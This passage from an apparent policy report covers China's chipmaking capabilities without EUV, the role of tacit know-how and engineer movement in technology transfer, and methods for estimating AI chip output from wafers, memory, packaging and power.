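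SMIC used multiple patterning to make and sell 7 nm chips in 2022 without any EUV machines, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. SMIC has since pushed the technique further. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026), STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner cut open a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's most advanced process. They attribute the 32.5 nm pitch of its finest wires to two rounds of spacers. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are consistent with a single round, and some higher layers have a pitch of about 80 nm, close to the limit of one exposure.

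N+3 has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that, unlike N+3, uses EUV. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm process and finds it well short of the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell, though some reports call it 5 nm. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that a further generation could reach TSMC's 5 nm density without EUV, but only by using two rounds of spacers on more layers, with higher costs and less room for error. Multiple patterning is therefore proven at 7 nm, and using it to reach 5 nm is plausible but much harder.

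#### Why errors accumulate

Each extra mask is another chance to put part of the pattern in the wrong place. If one layer lands 1 nm too far to the right and the next 1 nm too far to the left, their features are 2 nm out of line. In a pattern with a pitch of 32.5 nm, the average line or gap is about 16 nm wide, so a 2 nm error is an eighth of its width. Random errors partly cancel, but the total still grows with the number of steps. If four steps each have a typical error of 1 nm and each is aligned to the one before, the typical total error is 2 nm.

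Spacers avoid some of this because the thickness of the film sets the distance between lines, but the fab still needs additional masks to cut the lines into separate wires, and those cuts have to land in the right places. Each round of film and etching can also leave lines of uneven width. In SMIC's finest layer, the wires vary between about 21.5 and 24 nm.

#### What it costs in exposures

AEI counts more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm chip and says that about a dozen critical layers need two or four times the usual number of DUV exposures. That would add 12 to 36 exposures, or 15–45%. AEI itself calculates a larger burden, with Chinese fabs using 50–100% more immersion-machine hours per wafer than TSMC needs with EUV. Both estimates can be right, because many of the 80 steps don't need an immersion machine.

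The penalty on a critical layer is much larger than the average. An immersion machine exposes 275–330 wafers an hour, so it can finish only about 70–80 an hour on a layer that needs four exposures. A current EUV machine finishes 220 an hour in a single pass.

However, AEI's method probably overestimates how much lithography quadruple patterning requires. It treats the technique as four exposures, and Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* also describes SMIC as exposing some layers up to four times. But if STEEL Team and colleagues are right about the spacers, SMIC prints the basic lines of its finest layer once and does much of the remaining work with deposition and etching machines. Counting only lithography machines would then be a poor way to estimate how many chips SMIC can make.

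### Checking the 20% yield figure

AEI also says that SMIC's 5 nm process has yields "as low as 20 percent" and costs 40–50% more than TSMC's. The source it cites, T0@st's news post *SMIC Reportedly On Track to Finalize 5 nm Process in 2025*, gives the same cost difference but a yield of "roughly one-third". The post relays a social-media summary of a report by Kiwoom Securities, a South Korean broker.

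Even the one-third figure may be a garbled version of an earlier report. The Financial Times, citing industry sources, had reported that SMIC's prices were 40–50% above TSMC's and that its yield was less than one-third *of TSMC's*. TrendForce's summary applies these figures to both 5 nm and 7 nm, while Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* applies the yield to 7 nm alone. If TSMC's yield were 60%, a third of it would be 20%, which might explain AEI's number, but AEI shows no such calculation.

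PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear* gives a yield of 20%, which it attributes to one unnamed analyst. The article is about a Huawei laptop chip that Chinese media had described as 5 nm. Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* reports that TechInsights later found SMIC had made the chip on its older 7 nm process. Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent claims tipster* reports a much higher estimate from one tipster, along with another tipster's claim that the first had made it up.

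The 20% figure is therefore a rumour and too weak a basis for policy. Lapedus also describes SMIC's 5 nm yields as poor, which is plausible given the added steps, but the actual number is not public. Analysts who need a number can check whether their conclusion holds at 20%, 33% and 60%, since the same wafers produce three times as many working chips at 60% as at 20%.

SMIC's 40–50% price premium over TSMC could be per wafer or per working chip. If it is per wafer, and SMIC gets a third as many working chips from each wafer, each working chip costs 4.2 to 4.5 times as much as TSMC's. If it already allows for defective chips, the extra cost is fairly small for a government that wants its own supply.

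### Four tests for any machine

The EUV case suggests four things to find out about any chipmaking machine: how long its maker took to get from prototype to volume production, how many parts have only one source, how much error the machine can tolerate, and how much servicing it needs.

A prototype is a poor guide to when volume production will start. ASML took about 17 years to get from its first EUV prototype to volume production. Even with that experience, its next generation, the high-aperture machine, took almost ten years of work, though ASML designed it to share as much as possible with the standard model. The company expects it to start supporting high-volume production only in 2027. Chinese engineers in Shenzhen have a prototype that generates EUV light, but it had produced no working chips when Reuters described it in December 2025.

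The number of irreplaceable suppliers is a better guide to how hard the parts are to obtain than the total number of suppliers. ASML buys about 80% of its materials from its 5,100 suppliers, so someone copying the machines with a full set of ASML's own drawings would still have to find most of the parts. Many of those parts will be ordinary. The serious obstacles are the ones ASML describes in its list of business risks as "single-source key components", including the Zeiss optics.

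Bad alignment is a worse flaw in a copied machine than a weak light source, which only makes it slow. With a tenth of the power ASML had in 2018, a machine might expose 12 wafers an hour. No commercial chipmaker would buy it, but a government that couldn't get anything better might. If the same machine placed its patterns 10 nm off, its advanced chips wouldn't work, however much money and time the government spent. Anyone assessing a state-backed copy should therefore give less weight to speed than a commercial buyer would, and more to optics and alignment.

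Servicing gives the maker some influence after the sale. ASML runs customer support around the clock, with engineers near the fabs who resolve about 95% of problems locally. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. AEI says that immersion machines need specialist maintenance about every six months and that ASML often provides it in China. A company copying the machines would have to build a similar support organisation. With regular care, the machines last a long time, and ASML says about 95% of those it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. A ban on new sales alone would therefore leave a buyer with its existing machines for many years.

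### The same tests on an etching machine

An etching machine often removes material with a precision of a few atoms, but it scores lower than an EUV machine on most of the tests. Three main companies sell etching machines, which suggests that no single company controls a part as hard to replace as the Zeiss mirrors. The machine also etches the whole wafer at once, following a pattern that lithography has already laid down.

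Newcomers can also enter the market for etching machines more easily. A fab can try a new etching machine on one undemanding step and compare the results with those from its existing machines. Fabs already adjust individual etching chambers routinely and send wafers to whichever ones give the best yield, so they can find a use for a machine that is not yet as good as the leaders' and improve it through use. In a prototype EUV machine, many difficult things have to work before it can print anything worth selling.

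Chinese firms have advanced faster in etching and deposition than in lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China's toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, while in lithography China is at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. But KLA is mainly an inspection company, so a comparison with Lam or Applied Materials would be more useful. Sales figures also don't separate machines for advanced chips from those for simple ones.

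Progress in etching still weakens the lithography controls somewhat. Spacers need precise deposition and etching, so as China's own machines for these steps improve, SMIC can get more from the immersion machines it already has.

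## Judging how much rests on unwritten know-how

Policymakers sometimes find it reassuring that a rival who gets the machines will still lack the tacit knowledge to run them. That is hard to test because nobody can measure unwritten knowledge. The best evidence comes from cases where people had the instructions and tried to do the work without the experts.

### Lasers, sapphire and bombs

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) traced how other laboratories learned to make it. Collins asked each laboratory he found for the names of others, and identified seven in Britain that had built the laser or were trying to. A questionnaire to every British physics department and searches of grant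 applications and citations turned up no more. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build it. Even the experts didn't always know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A second laboratory found this impossibly difficult. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a fourth used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

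Collins doesn't claim that written instructions could never be enough. He notes that a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Some of the missing knowledge was merely secret. Competing scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered little, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that published articles never contain enough for others to repeat the work.

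The sapphire case lasted much longer. A team at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals had a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million at room temperature. Q measures how slowly a ringing object falls silent. Physicists wanted high-Q mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors, but for about 20 years nobody outside Moscow measured a Q of more than about 50 million in sapphire. For *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) interviewed the physicists involved and watched a Glasgow group at work.

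The Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they had no success. After another week together in June 1999, they measured a Q above 100 million. The Russian hung his crystals from very short threads of fine silk, which he greased by running them across his nose or behind his ear. He also made tiny adjustments for days, whereas the Glasgow group would have accepted the first consistent reading. A Russian book had mentioned the grease and suggested pork fat, but words couldn't convey the right amount.

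Collins attributes only part of the delay to tacit knowledge. Western physicists also suspected that the Russians had special crystals, and some doubted the results altogether, which gave them less reason to persist. In July 1999 an Australian group reported repeating the measurement independently, using tungsten wire. Once the Glasgow group had learned the skill, one member was also able to repeat the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

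*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the unwritten know-how would die with the people who had it. A later government could still build a bomb, but it would have to reinvent part of the work.

Their evidence came from the history of the first atomic bomb, interviews with nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories, and the spread of the bomb to other countries. As MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*, the first plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff, largely because practical problems proved harder than they had looked. One designer told the interviewers that he had tried to put his knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. The Soviet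 team had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to build its own, slightly longer than the American project had taken.

There are good reasons to discount some of this, including several that MacKenzie and Spinardi give themselves. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a motive to stress judgement that only testing could teach. Most programmes also had to produce uranium or plutonium, so their length doesn't show how hard the design was. Britain, which had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, took five years, a year longer than the Soviet Union took with documents alone. Money and urgency evidently mattered a great deal too.

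The Livermore weapons laboratory ran a more direct test in the 1960s, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they produced a credible design. But they didn't have to build it, and the national programmes had most of their trouble with engineering and manufacture.

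These studies support the view that documents are often not enough, but they give much less support to the idea that know-how stays with its original holders when a rival can hire the experts. In the laser and sapphire cases, personal contact solved the problem.

### Where the know-how sits in a fab

Some of a fab's most valuable knowledge is written down. An etching recipe, for example, lists the gases in the chamber, their pressure, the electrical power and how long the etch runs. It is stored as a computer file that a departing engineer could copy in seconds.

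Knowing how to adjust the recipe is harder to copy. Two machines of the same model can behave slightly differently, and a machine can drift as it ages or change after cleaning. Engineers learn from experience which setting to change and by how much. Maintenance crews learn which small irregularities they can ignore and which mean they should stop the machine before it ruins a batch.

Combining hundreds of steps is a separate skill, known as process integration. A film that is slightly too thick may cause no trouble until a much later step, so a change that improves one step can lower the yield of the whole process. Engineers trace a defect by working backwards through the steps, often weeks after the mistake. The pattern of dead chips on the wafer gives them clues, since a line may indicate a scratch and a ring near the edge may indicate uneven etching. But several faults can leave similar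 patterns, so engineers have to decide what to check first.

*China's Chips Manhattan Project And The Semiconductor Skills Race*, an opinion piece in CleanTechnica, argues that chipmaking know-how comes from "repeated exposure to failure under production pressure" and that nobody can train a yield engineer in six months. That is plausible, but the article gives no measurements of how long training takes.

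Written and unwritten knowledge need different protection. A company can lock up its recipes, encrypt them and sue anyone who takes them, but it can't stop an engineer who resigns from taking her judgement with her.

### What learning curves measure

Economists measure learning in a factory by how far the cost of each unit falls when total output to date doubles. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) estimated this from quarterly data on seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by about 20% per doubling, mostly because yields rose. Early in a chip's production, as much as 90% of output could be defective, and with experience that share could fall below 10%.

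They also estimated that a firm learned three times as much from each chip it made itself as from each chip another firm made. Firms learned as much from foreign firms as from other firms in their own country.

A simplified version of their result shows why that matters:

cost per chip = a × E^(−0.32)

Here *a* is a constant and E is experience, counted as the firm's own output plus a third of everyone else's. With this exponent, cost falls by 20% each time E doubles. Suppose a leader has made a million chips and a newcomer 10,000. The newcomer's E is about 343,000 and the leader's about 1,003,000, so the newcomer's costs are only 41% higher. If the newcomer learned nothing from the leader, its costs would be 4.4 times the leader's, so isolation from the rest of the industry would hurt it far more than a late start.

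Irwin and Klenow measured spillovers in a fairly open industry. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial policy in the global semiconductor sector*, also find that chipmaking knowledge crosses borders, and think that technology transfers, chip designers and suppliers probably carry it. All three channels involve deliberate dealings between companies, which can choose to exclude a country. Export controls can therefore slow learning even when they don't explicitly cover knowledge, because a fab that can't buy a machine also misses the advice of the engineers who would have installed it.

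The 20% figure includes improvements that engineers wrote down, so it doesn't measure tacit knowledge alone. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later analysis of DRAM makers, finds a smaller effect after accounting for firms that make several products at once, and finds that learning is fastest early in a product's life. The data also come from firms that shipped chips, so they leave out companies that never reached a saleable yield.

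Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM did little to reduce costs in the next, with a marginally significant effect in only two of the seven generations. This is their most encouraging result for a newcomer, because the leader's past output may matter less than it seems if the newcomer can get the machines for the next generation. But the finding may not hold for today's processors, since SMIC built its most advanced process by extending its 7 nm one.

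### Moving a process with the owner's help

A company that opens a second fab has every reason to share what it knows, so its experience gives a rough minimum for how hard a transfer is. Under Intel's approach, called Copy Exactly, the new fab installs the same machines as the one that developed the process and runs them with the same settings. Engineers also match details of the building and its supplies that nobody has shown to matter, and they can't make changes at one site without agreement from the others. They compare measurements from the two fabs until the results match.

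Copy Exactly makes sense if even the experts don't know everything that makes their process work. By copying everything, they also copy the parts they haven't noticed. A fab under export controls can't do this, because it can't buy all the same machines or send its staff to train at the original site. For each substitute machine, its engineers have to work out some of the recipe again.

TSMC's move to Arizona is the best-known recent transfer. The company announced the project in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it delayed the start to 2025, and its chairman blamed a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to Arizona and brought hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for training. By mid-2024, about half of the roughly 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan.

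The first fab began volume production of 4 nm chips in late 2024, ahead of the revised date. In October 2024, the head of TSMC's American business reportedly told a webinar that the fab's yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Goldberg (2024) recalls that many observers had expected the project to fail, partly because chipmaking depends so much on learning by doing.

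The yield figure is the company's own and dates from before volume production. TSMC had also been making 4 nm chips in Taiwan for about two years, so it was moving a process that already worked well. Even so, the Arizona plant is strong evidence that a company can transfer its know-how overseas in a few years if it sends enough people. It is poor evidence about a rival, which would have to manage without TSMC's staff, suppliers and records.

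### The prototype in Shenzhen

China's EUV project tests what a government can do without ASML's help. Reuters reported, based mainly on two people with knowledge of the project, that a team of former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. The team first tried to match the size of ASML's machine, then made its own many times larger to get more power. Chinese authorities didn't respond to Reuters' questions.

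In 2019, China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, offering signing bonuses that started at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000) and help with buying a home. The Shenzhen team includes Chinese-born engineers and scientists who had recently retired from ASML and so had fewer professional ties to hold them back. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus, and once inside he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

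About 100 recent graduates take apart and copy components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera over each desk films them as they dismantle and reassemble parts, and those who succeed get a bonus. The filming is an attempt to record the kind of knowledge that Collins thought people had to see for themselves. A film can show the order in which someone fits the parts together, but it is less likely to show why a part that looks correct doesn't work.

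Parts for the prototype come from older ASML machines and second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the buyer. The prototype also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to two of Reuters' sources. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it wasn't aware of such reports. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes across China.

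By December 2025 the machine had still not made any working chips. Its main weakness was the optics, because the researchers had struggled to obtain systems like those from Zeiss. A research institute in Changchun had fed the EUV light into the optical system, which still needed a lot of refinement. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

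One reading is that know-how was a real barrier. Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. China had money and many well-trained physicists before it recruited them, and these evidently weren't enough. The optics also fit this reading, since the project is weakest in the part that Zeiss makes, and Reuters describes recruits from ASML but none from Zeiss. But making good mirrors also takes special equipment, so a lack of people may not be the whole explanation.

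The opposite reading is that China overcame the barrier by hiring people who had the know-how. A bonus of $700,000 is trivial compared with the cost of an EUV machine, and 100 such bonuses would come to $70 million. CleanTechnica's article suggests that the project needed hundreds of people who understood how such systems behave in production, not thousands who had built them, so it didn't have to recruit most of ASML's workforce.

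Both readings can be true, and together they suggest that tacit knowledge gave only temporary protection. A few experienced people were probably enough to get the prototype working. Running it all day in a fab at a useful yield takes a different kind of experience, which the team will have to gain on its own machine.

### Engineers who move and files that leak

Liang Mong-song's career shows how much know-how one person may carry. He was a senior research manager at TSMC until 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, and a Taiwanese court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. By then Samsung had started volume production of 14 nm chips, some months before TSMC did the same with its rival 16 nm process. Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC in 2017, and SMIC began making 14 nm chips two years later.

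Samsung and SMIC also had large engineering teams and good machines, so their advances can't be credited to him alone. His career also shows the limits of a court order. The order came years after he joined Samsung and expired before he moved to SMIC.

Courts are better at dealing with stolen documents. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over information about TSMC's 2 nm process. One had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, and the prosecutors said he wanted to help the Japanese toolmaker's etching machines qualify for TSMC's production lines. Taiwanese law treats the theft of the country's most sensitive technologies for use abroad as a national security offence. Braun reports in *Export Controls only Partially Protect Europe's Chip Know-How* that courts have issued verdicts under this law in a case of stolen TSMC know-how.

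*Beyond Borders* (Girardi and Horan, 2026) assesses the risk of Chinese interference in three Dutch industries and rates it "very high" for semiconductors. The study, funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, relies on public sources and interviews. It cites a hacking group that stole chip designs from the Dutch company NXP between 2017 and 2020, and a former ASML employee who joined Huawei after ASML accused him of taking secrets. It also describes XTAL, which former ASML employees founded in 2014. ASML accused them of taking source code and won $845 million in damages. According to Reuters, the engineer ASML sued filed for bankruptcy and still works in Beijing with government support.

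The rating is a judgement, and the study contains no new espionage cases. Girardi and Horan go too far when they use XTAL as evidence that Beijing coerces employees into stealing. ASML's lawsuit concerned theft for personal gain, and later support from the Chinese government doesn't prove that it planned the theft. They are more convincing on the broader point that controls on products and investments don't stop knowledge from leaving through staff, research partners or less well-protected suppliers.

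The best-documented thefts mostly involved files, such as source code and chip designs. That may be because copying files leaves evidence. An engineer who remembers what worked may break no law, and if he did, a prosecutor would have trouble proving it.

### Controls on people

The United States has the broadest control. Since October 2022, its "US persons" rule has required a licence from BIS to help certain Chinese fabs develop or make advanced chips. It covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as American companies and anyone in the United States. American toolmakers withdrew staff from Chinese fabs soon after the rule took effect. BIS later exempted many individuals who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries.

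The rule is quick to apply, and it covers advice and labour as well as goods. But it can't restrict a Chinese citizen who trained at ASML in the Netherlands and has moved to Shenzhen. It may also force an American engineer with a settled career at a Chinese chip company to choose between job and citizenship, unless BIS grants a licence.

Staff screening is meant to stop the loss earlier. The Dutch government told Reuters that it was developing rules under which "knowledge institutions" would have to screen people with access to sensitive technology. Girardi and Horan recommend risk-based, non-discriminatory security checks for the most sensitive jobs in the chip industry. Such checks may find someone with undisclosed debts or links to a foreign agency, but they are much less likely to identify an honest employee who will accept a generous offer after retiring.

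Confidentiality agreements last beyond employment, but they are hard to enforce across borders. ASML says it can't control where former employees work, and European privacy law limits how far it can track them. But ASML restricts EUV information to selected staff. This reduces what any one person can take away, though it presumably also makes it harder for engineers to solve problems together.

Screening by nationality would be unjust to the great majority who have done nothing wrong, and companies that did it would lose many of the few people who can do the work. CleanTechnica's article roughly estimates that Chinese nationals earn 20–35% of the world's new doctorates in fields relevant to EUV light sources, and 15–30% in precision optics. Even if those figures are too high, the loss would be large.

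Exclusion can also send talent to the rival. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech. In 1955 it let him leave for China, where he later led the missile programme.

Tighter limits on changing jobs also have a drawback at home. Irwin and Klenow mention the common belief in Silicon Valley that engineers who move between firms spread production experience through the industry. If that is right, long bans on working for competitors would slow the industry they are meant to protect. Paying experts well to stay, or to remain as part-time advisers after retirement, doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, and it might be cheap compared with what a rival gains by recruiting them.

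### Testing a claim that know-how protects a stage

1. Has anyone failed with the right machines and instructions? If every failed rival also lacked a key machine, the machine may be the real obstacle.
2. How many people would a rival need to hire, and how many of them have already left or retired? A skill spread across a thousand specialists is safer than one that 20 people could rebuild elsewhere.
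3. How long does a transfer take when the owner helps? TSMC needed more than four years in Arizona, including construction. A rival without help will usually need longer, unless it already has a working fab and experienced staff.
4. How quickly does a newcomer find out what went wrong? It can learn fast by trial and error if a test takes an hour, but not if a mistake shows up only weeks later in a finished chip.
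5. Could a different method avoid the difficult skill? The Australian group didn't need the Russians' greased silk.
6. Will the knowledge still matter in the next generation? If not, a control that relies on it will weaken when the technology changes, even if nobody leaks anything.

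## Estimating computing capacity from wafers, memory and power

A government may know which chipmaking machines a rival has and how well the rival's engineers run them without knowing how much AI computing capacity the rival produces. Chip companies rarely publish that figure, so analysts estimate it in steps. They start with the number of wafers a fab finishes each month and work out how many good dies each wafer yields. Then they check whether there is enough memory and packaging to turn the dies into finished chips, and multiply the number of chips by the performance of each. Finally, they check whether there is enough electricity to run the chips.

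### From wafers to working dies

TSMC publishes its revenue from each node but not the number of wafers, so Epoch AI divides the revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, $8 billion of 3 nm revenue at about $20,000 a wafer implied 400,000 wafers, or roughly 133,000 a month. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 for the same quarter.

A common approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

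dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

Here *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *A* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts off. Nvidia's H100 has a die of 814 mm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print. On a 300 mm wafer:

70,686 / 814 − 942 / 40.3 = 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

Fabs can't use the outermost few millimetres of a wafer. If the unusable ring is 3 mm wide, as Epoch AI assumes, the count drops to about 60.

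Some of those dies will have defects. If defects land at random and any one of them ruins a die, the share of perfect dies is:

yield = exp(−A × D)

*D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre, and *A* is the die's area, now also in square centimetres, which is 8.14 cm² for the H100. If *D* is 0.1, the yield is exp(−0.814), or 44%, so about 28 of the 63 dies are perfect. If *D* is 0.3, the yield is under 9%, and only five or six dies are perfect.

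Real yields are better than this because chipmakers also sell imperfect dies. An AI processor has many copies of the same computing block, so the maker can switch off faulty copies and still sell the chip. A full H100 die has 144 of these blocks, but Nvidia sells it with no more than 132 switched on. As a rough illustration, if these blocks filled half the die and there were always enough spares, only defects in the other half would matter.

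| Defects per cm² | Perfect dies out of 63 | Saleable dies if half the area has spares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 5 or 6 | 19 |

The 42 saleable dies amount to a yield of 67%, within the 50–85% that Epoch AI considers typical for advanced nodes.

Yield falls steeply as dies get larger. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of a Huawei phone chip's 137 mm² dies work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. This probably explains why Huawei built its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, from two dies of about 400 mm² each. At that defect density, a wafer gives about 50 good dies of 400 mm², enough for 25 chips, but only eight good dies of 800 mm².

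### The scarcest input sets the output

Each model of AI chip needs logic dies, HBM and packaging in fixed proportions, so whichever runs out first limits how many chips a company can make. Nvidia's B300, its main chip before Rubin, has two dies about as large as the H100's and eight stacks of HBM holding 288 gigabytes in total. Suppose Nvidia had bought the entire supply of each input in the fourth quarter of 2025 and made nothing but B300s. Epoch AI's supply estimates give these limits:

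| Input | Supply in the quarter | B300s per unit of supply | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (TSMC's 5 nm family) | 576,000 wafers | 21 per wafer | 12.1 million |
| CoWoS packaging | About 198,000 wafers | 14 per wafer | 2.8 million |
| HBM | $11.2 billion | One per $4,320 | 2.6 million |

The packaging row uses the die-count formula again, with an area of 2,600 mm² for the two processor dies and eight memory stacks. The HBM row assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. At $12, the HBM limit would rise to 3.2 million and packaging would become the tighter limit. The calculation therefore shows that logic was plentiful, but not whether packaging or HBM was the tighter limit.

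Usage figures can show which input is closer to full use. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers used 97% of the world's HBM that quarter and 84% of CoWoS capacity. A year earlier, the same companies used 98% of CoWoS capacity and about two-thirds of HBM.

HBM is still the scarcest input in late 2026. In August, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to demand doubling in the next year but that supply would allow only about 70% growth (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, 2026). He named memory as a key constraint (Asianet Newsable, *Memory Stocks Surge Overnight After Nvidia More Than Doubles Purchases*). By late October, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*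 (2026) attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts.

Those contracts mostly concern future supply. Prices are better evidence of a current shortage, and Nvidia's finance chief described "extreme pricing conditions" in memory, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'* (2026). Meanwhile, packaging supply has been catching up with demand. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a TrendForce projection that the shortfall in CoWoS packaging would shrink from about 20% in early 2026 to 10% by the end of the year.

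There is a reasonable case that logic wafers are the tighter limit. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expected demand for TSMC's 3 nm lines to exceed their capacity in the second half of 2026. SemiAnalysis calculated that moving a quarter of the 3 nm wafers for smartphones to AI would allow 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. But logic is a softer limit than HBM because Nvidia can outbid phone makers for wafers that TSMC already produces, a point that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) makes about earlier years. Nvidia can't do the same with HBM, because AI chips already take nearly all of it. Memory makers can convert lines from ordinary DRAM, but HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity.

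Packaging capacity is also tight. In October, TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% price rise for CoWoS, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* adds that Rubin may take up to seven times as long to test as chips of the H100's generation. If memory makers expanded faster than expected, one of these other limits would soon constrain chip production instead.

### Adding up performance and power

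Chips differ so much in speed that adding them up requires a common unit, such as the TPP of the US export rules. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

This is the "dense" rating. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications. An analyst who used the higher figure by mistake would halve the number of chips in every estimate.

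In November 2026, BIS set a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for the computing power that a data centre may offer a Chinese company before the chips going there need a licence, according to the National Law Review (2026). In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s is 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server but not cooling. At that rate, 758 chips draw 0.95 megawatts, and cooling brings the total to about 1 megawatt. As a check, Epoch AI estimates that a large Amazon site built for Anthropic has 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. That is about 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, or 1.2 megawatts for 758, though the site uses different chips.

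Rubin GPUs have a TPP of 140,000 each, so the same threshold is only 86 chips, which is more than one NVL72 rack but less than two. Even at 3 kilowatts per chip, 86 Rubins would need about a quarter of a megawatt. An inspector who knows a site's power supply therefore also needs to know which chips it contains to judge whether it is over the limit.

### Nvidia's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with as much combined computing power as 23 million H100s. Epoch starts from the world's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), assumes that Nvidia gets 52% of it, and calculates how many chips that memory can supply.

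The average chip in this estimate is equivalent to 3.9 H100s. A B300 is equivalent to roughly 2.5 and a Rubin to 8.8, so about 22% of the chips, or 1.3 million, would have to be Rubins. The estimate depends more on this mix than on any other assumption. If Rubin's share were 10%, the total would be 18.5 million H100-equivalents, and at 30% it would be 26 million.

The 22% figure may be too high. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). At an assumed $60,000 per chip, that is about 330,000 Rubins, so production would have to rise steeply to reach 1.3 million by the end of the year.

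Revenue gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on memory. Nvidia's data-centre sales for its financial year to January 2027 should come to about $390 billion, based on three quarters of results and its forecast for the fourth. If 84% of that comes from computing hardware rather than networking, as it did for most of the previous financial year, the chips and their servers bring in about $330 billion. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at roughly $40,000. If Nvidia sold only B300s at that price, it would sell 8.3 million of them, with the computing capacity of 21 million H100s.

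The two methods' estimates differ by 40% on the number of chips but by about 10% on computing power, because the revenue method assumes a larger number of less powerful chips. A total of 20 million H100-equivalents, give or take a few million, is consistent with both. At 2–3 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, Epoch AI's 5.9 million chips would need 12–18 gigawatts. By comparison, all the world's data centres drew an average of about 47 gigawatts in 2024.

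Counting only Nvidia's output also leaves out other American designs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's total.

### Huawei's output in 2026

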